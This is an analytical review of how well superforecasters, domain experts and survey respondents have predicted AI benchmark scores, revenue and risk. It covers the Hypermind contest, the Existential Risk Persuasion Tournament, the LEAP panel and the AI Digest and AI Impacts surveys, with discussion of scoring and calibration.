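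Experts can also have reasons to say things they don't believe. IFP gives the example of science funding agencies, which may want to sound optimistic about the projects they have backed. If so, their public statements are a poor guide to what their staff would predict in a contest that rewarded accuracy.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would separate subject knowledge from forecasting skill by comparing four groups: people with both, people with only subject knowledge, people with only forecasting skill, and people with neither. Most of these studies compared just two groups and left out experts with forecasting experience, who did best in the disease study.

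All four groups would need to

- answer the same questions, within the experts' specialties, and update on the same dates;
- receive the same short training, the same pay and the same access to information;
- state their forecasts in the same way, with the same number of people and the same method combining each group's answers.

The researchers would also have to select both the forecasters and the experts by their scores on earlier questions. Otherwise they'd be comparing the best forecasters with average experts. That comparison could still be useful to policymakers, who may be choosing between an excellent forecaster and an average expert. IFP notes that forecasters have public records, so a policymaker can find the best ones, while it is hard to tell from a list of publications which expert forecasts well. But this comparison would not show that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge.

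Finally, the test should include a simple statistical forecast, such as a trend line, because if that beats both groups, it hardly matters which group was more accurate.

### General skill or subject knowledge?

One argument that forecasting skill is general is that superforecasters' habits, such as starting from base rates and updating often, apply outside geopolitics. Accuracy also carried over between types of question in the Good Judgment Project. The superforecasters' better ranges on development programmes fit this view, because knowing the limits of one's knowledge should help on any subject.

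Clancy also argues that people who study catastrophes may have been unusually worried about them to begin with, and that their work rarely gives them feedback on whether they worry too much. Superforecasters who are too optimistic lose points and can adjust. Clancy cites a tournament on threats to humanity in which participants estimated the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI gave 0.14%, and the third least worried gave 0.01%. AI has nothing to do with asteroids, so these answers probably reflect general pessimism or optimism. Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that superforecasters are closer to the truth than experts on the risk of biological catastrophe.

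Short tournaments give very little feedback on rare events. If a disaster does not happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% both get Brier scores of almost zero. A superforecaster could underestimate the risk of disasters for a whole career without getting a noticeably worse score.

The case for subject knowledge is strongest where there are no base rates. Forecasters can count past resignations to estimate whether a president will resign, but they have nothing comparable to count when asked whether a new technique will work, so they must understand the technique. IFP's extreme example is research mathematics, where outsiders would not even understand the question. Base rates can also mislead when something unusual is happening. Large invasions are rare, which was a good reason to doubt that Ukraine would be invaded until forecasters knew what the troops were doing.

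Subject knowledge is also harder to acquire than calibration. The project's short training module improved people's scores, whereas becoming an epidemiologist takes years. It may therefore make sense to start with experts and train them in calibration. The disease results are consistent with this, although experts who take up forecasting may already have had a talent for it. Good forecasters reply that they can learn enough for most questions by reading what experts have written, which is more plausible when experts have written about the question itself.

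Warren Hatch of Good Judgment said in response to the Arb review that using superforecasters and experts together gives the best results. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) state in *AIA Forecaster* that superforecasting ability does not necessarily transfer between domains, but they give no evidence of a domain where it failed to.

### What to expect on AI questions

These studies suggest that superforecasters and AI experts will be about equally accurate on short-range questions with plenty of public data. In one later tournament, the two groups did equally well across 38 questions on several subjects. Superforecasters should be better at giving ranges wide enough to contain the answer. AI researchers should have an advantage when the answer depends on their laboratories' unpublished results or on technical details, such as whether a new training method will keep working with more computing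 power.

None of the studies gives a reason to expect either group to beat the other by 30%. A gap that large between two reports on AI is more likely to come from how the organisers combined the forecasts, or how recently the forecasters had updated them, than from which group made them.

Leech and Yagudin thought it 40% likely that expertise matters enough in complex fields such as machine learning to justify looking beyond generalist forecasters. They recommended recruiting competent machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting and keeping those who score well.

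## Two tournaments that asked about AI benchmarks

In two tournaments, experienced forecasters predicted what scores AI systems would reach on named benchmarks by fixed dates. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the first in 2021. In the second, held in 2022, superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions, which makes it a fairer comparison of the two groups than most comparisons outside AI. In both tournaments, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

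### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's contest ran on Hypermind, the company behind the disease forecasts in the previous section. It opened in August 2021 and stayed open until the end of September. Participants had to predict the best score that any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a whole probability distribution each time. The benchmarks were

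- MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with no answer options to choose from;
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to professional level;
- Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos;
- a version of CIFAR-10, an image recognition test, in which someone has altered the pictures to fool the system.

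Each benchmark had a single prize pool of $5,000 covering all four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) calculates that, with 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question.

These participants came from Hypermind's own pool and had not been selected for top accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, so they were not superforecasters in the strict sense. People sometimes call them that anyway, as Steinhardt did in a later ranking that used the word for any generalist with a strong record. Eli Lifland, a well-known forecaster who took part, objected when Steinhardt described him as a superforecaster. According to Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, he finished 70th out of 146 in the contest's 2022 round, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions that the crowd also missed badly.

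The first results came in after less than a year:

| Benchmark | Crowd's central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the crowd's 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the answer nine times out of ten. If the crowd had been well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more of the four results would have fallen outside their intervals only about 5% of the time. The other two results were inside the intervals, though towards the edges. Progress on the altered images was slower than expected, so the crowd's errors were not all in the same direction.

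The crowd's forecasts for MATH were far too low. In August 2021 the record was 6.9%, and the crowd expected it to rise to 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the crowd expected such fast progress, but the record almost reached the 2025 figure in the first year.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics, whose results appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. According to Steinhardt, the previous record was about 7%. If Minerva's results had appeared a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic. The forecasts for later years would still have been far too low, so they are better evidence of a mistake than the 2022 result alone.

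### Was the contest to blame?

The prizes were small, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Lifland wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD [standard deviation] so low???" He later thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. But he had not reached the limit on MATH, and was about 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

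Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They used software that accepted any distribution, and gave only about a 25% chance to a MATH score above 50.3% in 2026. The record at least reached that level four years early. So better pay, a better interface and more interest in AI did not prevent a large underestimate.

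A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Only a few systems had been tested on MATH by 2021, so a forecaster who knew of such cases had reason to allow for a sudden jump in scores. The commenter admitted that this was easier to see in hindsight.

Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd, because he had expected slower progress than the crowd did and seemed to be more optimistic than his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any existing system. But no group of researchers had recorded forecasts in advance, so his claim is a guess.

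### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. By that date the record had risen to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus users, whose forecast he recorded on the same date as his own, expected slightly faster progress and were slightly more accurate.

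The Hypermind crowd could keep updating until mid-August, a month longer, but did worst overall. Its range for MATH was narrow and contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside its range. Its median for MMLU was 72.5% in July, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published techniques would already give 74.2%. One reader wondered whether the crowd's forecast included old predictions that people had never updated, which would explain part of the miss.

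Steinhardt concluded that he and Metaculus were both well calibrated. He acknowledged how few results there were, and two are not enough to establish calibration. Someone who knew little about AI but spread their probability very widely would also have found both results near the middle of their distribution. His reasons for expecting progress are more informative, because he wrote them down beforehand. He correctly expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because of larger general-purpose models. On MATH, he identified most sources of improvement but forgot that future models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

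The date of a forecast matters a great deal in such comparisons. When a Metaculus question on MMLU closed, the median forecast was 86.6%, and the question resolved at 86.4%. But users had presumably already seen the 86.4%, which was the score of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

Steinhardt's published evaluations cover 2022 and 2023, but the crowd's original MATH forecasts for 2024 and 2025 can be judged without further data. By June 2023 the record score was already well above the 31% predicted for 2024 and the 52% predicted for 2025, and a record cannot fall.

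Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts, and now ranked the AI experts in the 2022 tournament above its superforecasters. Both groups had forecast scores for 2024, which weren't known yet, so he compared their forecasts with those on Metaculus in August 2023. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. Steinhardt suggested that experts do better when they write down a formal forecast, with some reward for accuracy, than in casual conversation. He added that experts who choose to record forecasts may be better at it than those who don't.

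### How the persuasion tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and produced the estimates for asteroid and other natural disasters that Clancy cited. The organisers wanted to know how likely various catastrophes are, and whether people who disagree about them can persuade each other. Tetlock's research team published the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked applicants about their views on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. People who already worried about such threats were probably more likely to apply.

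According to the tournament's full report, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. The organisers' *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses the two numbers. The superforecasters were superforecasters in the strict sense, unlike the Hypermind crowd.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts on their own.
2. They discussed the questions in teams, with superforecasters and experts kept apart, and could revise their forecasts.
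3. Each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts, and the members tried to persuade one another.
4. Participants read another merged team's forecasts and arguments, and could revise their own a final time.

Clancy counts 59 questions, while the organisers count 172, probably because most questions asked about several dates. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions for 2024 and 2030. Prizes can't be paid for accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other participants will say.

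Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. The hope, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes it, had been that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce agreement. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%.

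Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their forecasts for 2024 and 2025 therefore went up to three years without revision, so superforecasters lost the advantage they usually get from frequent updating.

### What each group expected of AI

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

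| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts. The Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

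Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. But the same general improvement in language models raised all four, so they provide about as much evidence as one or two independent results.

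Steinhardt thought most superforecasters had missed the announcement of Minerva's record MATH score, which came shortly before the first forecasts were due, and that experts may have done better simply because they had seen it. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score was 55%, only a few points above that record. They later raised their forecasts, but these were still lower than the experts'.

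AI experts can also have unpublished information. One participant in both tournaments commented on Steinhardt's 2023 article that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Less precise inside knowledge, such as a sense that the next models would be much better, could have influenced other experts' forecasts.

Participants also forecast the most that developers would have spent on a single training run (the computation that produces a model) by the end of 2024. In 2023, the organisers reported in their summary that this forecast was already wrong. It must have been too low, because the maximum spent so far cannot fall.

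### How the answer ranges affect the figures

The 9.3% for MATH is the probability superforecasters gave to a range of scores containing the actual result, not to a score that high or higher. For numeric questions, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A distribution over many possible scores gives almost no probability to any exact one, so the organisers divided the possible answers into ranges, or bins, and used the probability in the bin that contained the result.

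The width of that range has a large effect. Suppose someone gives percentiles of 60, 72, 80, 87 and 95 for a benchmark score, and the result is 88. This is quite a good forecast, since its median is off by just 8 points. If we spread the probability evenly between the percentiles, the forecast gives 33% to the range from 80 to 90, 15% to the range from 85 to 90, and only 5% to the range from 87 to 89.

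So a probability of 7.2% or 25% is hard to judge on its own. Comparing the groups is more reliable, because both answered the same questions with the same ranges. We can learn little from the differences between rows of the table. QuALITY has the highest figures in both columns, but this could be due to wider ranges rather than better forecasts.

These figures also don't measure how close a wrong forecast was. A forecaster who put most of the probability just below the correct range gets the same figure as one who put it 30 points lower, if both gave the correct range the same probability. The continuous ranked probability score would penalize the second forecaster more.

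The Olympiad question asked for a year, so its ranges were periods of time. If the 2.3% covers all years up to 2025, the gold-level result came before the superforecasters' 5th percentile. If it covers only 2025, they may have given some additional probability to earlier years. Either way, they thought a result by 2025 was very unlikely.

### Equal accuracy over all 38 questions

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

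This is compatible with the experts' lead on AI because the four results in the table are only about a tenth of the 38. If experts had been ahead by half a standard deviation on those four and level on the rest, their average lead would have been about 0.05 standard deviations. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events, such as attacks with nuclear or biological weapons, and forecasters' scores barely differ when such events don't happen.

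The superforecasters also made smaller errors on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

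In both fields, experts expected more technological progress than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, including hydrogen. The experts' AI results could therefore reflect a habit of expecting rapid progress as well as better knowledge of AI. The experts in the two fields were mostly different people, so this doesn't prove that experts are generally too optimistic about their own subject.

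### Comparisons with the public and with simple rules

The organisers also collected forecasts from educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Superforecasters and experts had some skill or knowledge that these people lacked.

Individual participants, though, failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

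The no-change rule's good result can't have come from the AI benchmarks. In October 2022, it would have predicted that the MATH record would stay at about 50%, but the record rose to almost 70% within a year. It would also have predicted no Olympiad gold. The rule did well overall because few of the 38 questions involved rapid change. Testing how well trend lines predict AI specifically would take many more benchmarks.

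The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. On a bell curve, this is like moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. These results alone support using a group's median, checked against the trend, instead of the forecast of one superforecaster or expert.

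### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

Forecasts about extinction this century are hard to test, so it would help if we could use accuracy on near-term questions to decide whose long-term views to trust. The organisers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none were statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate.

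One likely reason is that 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly, particularly when the errors are correlated. If n questions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 38 questions and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is only about eight. The tournament's actual correlation may be higher or lower.

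Noise of this kind weakens any correlation with accuracy. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect measurement). If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.3, the risk estimates had 0.9, and the true correlation was 0.4, the expected correlation in the data would be about 0.21. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a result near zero is evidence against a strong relationship but doesn't rule out a weak one. Participants were also all fairly good forecasters, which makes it harder to see how greater skill would have changed their views.

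Better measurement might not have solved the problem. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. If both sides expect similar things by 2024, we can't use the 2024 results to judge which side is right about 2100. This was one reason for the later search for crux questions, near-term questions on which the two sides disagree.

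The two kinds of forecast also rely on different beliefs. Someone who predicted the MATH score perfectly could still think extinction is very unlikely, because they expect people to keep control of AI systems. A forecast that was far too low on MATH is also compatible with believing that AI will be extremely dangerous once it arrives. A good record on benchmarks is therefore evidence of good judgement about the speed of progress, but only indirect evidence of good judgement about its consequences.

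Reciprocal scoring gave a different result. A commenter on the organisers' summary noted that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave the lowest probabilities of disaster from AI. This may reflect good judgement, but Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Reciprocal scoring penalises that mistake even if their own estimates of the risk are correct.

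The next large set of answers is due in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's weaknesses, and the 2030 answers will help reduce it. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups gave that outcome a probability above 90%.

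## Expert panels and surveys on AI progress since 2024

After the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about AI roughly every month. Since late 2024, other organisations have surveyed newsletter readers and published AI researchers. As in 2022, most forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, though there were exceptions. Many of the best-known figures from these surveys are opinions about distant events, so nobody can score them yet.

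### How LEAP works

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, or "waves". They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twenty of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. (Most of the superforecasters earned the title in the IARPA tournament, and the rest on Good Judgment Open.)

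Each wave has five or six questions, often on a theme such as scientific discovery or robotics. Panelists give a probability for yes/no questions. For a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2026, they usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They see past values and the resolution criteria, and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

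Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. Earlier surveys of AI researchers typically paid people the same regardless of accuracy, so respondents had no financial reason to think hard or answer honestly. The prizes should help most on questions that resolve soon, because a prize for a 2040 forecast only motivates people who care about a payment many years away.

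The Forecasting Research Institute resolves some questions using the panel's own later answers. One asked whether the average panelist in 2030 will describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The answers to such a question are easy to misread, because a figure of 23% for "rapid" could be the chance that the panel as a whole will choose it or the share of panelists who will. A commenter on the institute's announcement of LEAP noted that the institute had revised its report because of an error involving this kind of framing.

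Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, were 14% of the invitees but 28% of the respondents. Staff of leading AI laboratories were 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the main results barely changed. But reweighting cannot correct the results if the laboratory staff who responded hold different views from those who didn't.

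LEAP's median forecasts also hide a lot of disagreement. The researchers pooled the experts' probability distributions on each question and split the variance of the result:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first term on the right measures how unsure individual experts are, and the second measures how much they disagree. Each accounted for about half of the total across all the questions. As an example of the disagreement, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts expected 9% or less and another quarter expected 30% or more.

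### LEAP's forecasts against results

The institute appears to have published results for individual questions but not yet scores for the whole panel. Some of the early results come from the institute's own posts, and others come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a scorecard by a LEAP panelist who writes about AI.

| Question | Median forecasts | Latest result given |
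|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

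FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Only 23% of the experts expected the best score to reach 90% by 2030, and it did so about four years early. Todd had forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026, which he reports was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The record was already about 40% at the end of 2025. The panel's error on this benchmark was large, and changing the figures by a few percentage points would not remove it.

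In the fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025. The question asks for the best score, so it will resolve at 33% or more even if the website later uses harder problems.

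Todd instead gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, but it is unclear which problem set he used. The institute still cited 33% as the recent result after its survey had closed on 20 December, so the higher score may come from the last days of the year, another set, or a later test. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set of that size, a score of 53% would be eight, only three more. A system that solves a third of such problems on average would solve eight or more of 15 about 9% of the time by chance. Both scores are well above the experts' forecast of 14%, which is about two problems out of 15.

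The result was closer on the time horizon question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the wave closed. That was just above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and just below the other two groups' medians. With more than seven months left, all three medians were probably too low, although some panelists may have seen the new result before answering.

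The same wave included a question about when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and so does going from 3.4 to 8. The experts therefore expected the first step to take eight months and the second to take more than three years. (The two medians may belong to different people, so no single expert need have believed this.)

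The revenue forecast is for annualised revenue, a company's recent sales projected over a full year. Todd takes the July figure from data kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The question resolves at the end of December, but the forecast will be too low unless the companies' revenue falls.

A fifth result shows how the information given to forecasters can distort a comparison. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the panelists had seen a baseline of 2% from an early version of a working paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If all these figures are comparable, panelists again underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, expecting it to double when it rose by only about 40%.

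### Are experts still ahead of superforecasters?

In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and that experts usually expected more progress when they differed. Both groups expected more progress than the public did. Experts had also been more bullish on AI than superforecasters in the persuasion tournament.

The gap had narrowed by the spring of 2026, and on some questions it had reversed. Superforecasters now expected eight-hour tasks two years earlier than experts did. Both groups also repeated a question from the first wave about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with 7 for a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06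 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

In a pilot study by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts of whether AI progress would accelerate threefold. If tests showed AI systems doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median expert would put the chance of that acceleration at 20.5%, and the median superforecaster at 18%. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

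Whether a forecaster is an expert or a superforecaster is a weaker guide to their views on AI than it was in 2022. The differences within each group are much larger than the difference between the groups' medians. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for most drug revenue in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

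A very different group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. At the end of 2024, AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, reports that 421 people took part. Most had heard about the survey from AI Digest's monthly newsletter or on X. Of the 73% who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

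These people chose to take part, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI professionals in general believe, though they can still be scored like anyone else's.

| Benchmark | Starting score shown | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
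| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts.)

The median respondent was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The largest miss was on Cybench. Some respondents who explained their forecasts thought laboratories would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because such scores might suggest their models were dangerous.

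The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was accurate partly by luck, because it combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came while the survey was open and raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The organisers updated the starting figures several weeks after the launch. The median forecast before o3 was well below the eventual result, and the median after it was somewhat too high.

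The starting and final scores were not always comparable either. OpenAI measured the 24% starting score itself, but Epoch AI measured the final score, and o3 reached only 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, though other models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. Errors of a few points on these questions therefore mean little, but such measurement problems can't easily explain the 20-point miss on Cybench.

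Even so, these respondents seem to have judged FrontierMath better than the LEAP panel did. They forecast 40% for the end of 2025, while Todd's 32% for the end of 2026 was high for the panel, which answered at least half a year later. This is only one benchmark, and enthusiasts' forecasts will look good in a year of rapid progress, but it shows that a panel of eminent people with money at stake will not always beat a group of newsletter readers.

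About a third of the respondents to each question also gave usable 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the answer, so as a group these respondents judged their uncertainty well. On revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the answer.

### Revenue, public concern and risk levels

The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error also came from an outdated baseline. The survey showed respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic were making about $6.4 billion between them. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given almost $22 billion, so the old baseline might explain about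 40% of the gap. The rest comes from underestimating the companies' growth.

Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem, but the share rose from roughly 0.4% to about 0.6%. The same respondents had underestimated revenue, so a general tendency to expect too little from AI can't explain all their errors.

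Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models in four categories. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that question got no answer. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 on the 0 to 1 scale, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time. However, three questions are very few, and the answers depended on how one company chose to classify its products.

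The biological forecast was too low mainly because respondents did not expect models to meaningfully help people with only basic training. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this subject in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (July 2025). According to Epoch AI, both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated "uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using a language model. However, underestimating uplift does not necessarily mean underestimating the number of attacks, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out. The experts in Gary Ackerman's survey, for example, had expected too many attacks.

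Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who gave later dates, but were about as accurate. The group with later dates scored slightly better on average, though the difference was well within what chance would produce. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

### Opinions about distant dates

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers about the future since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian press, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented,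 because those companies now publish less in such venues.

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The year by which researchers gave this a 50% chance has moved closer in each survey:

| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Respondents to the AI Digest survey considered nearly the same definition at about the same time, and half of them expected it to be met by 2030, 12 years before the 2042 date. The gap comes largely from who answered. Wording had an even larger effect. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply in 2042, it is hard to see why they would be unable to automate some occupation for another 56 years. Small differences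 in the definitions may explain part of this, but neither date deserves much confidence if wording can move the answer by half a century.

The survey's most quoted figure is the average probability of 18.3% that researchers gave to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% the year before. The estimate has no deadline, so it can't be checked on a set date as a benchmark forecast can.

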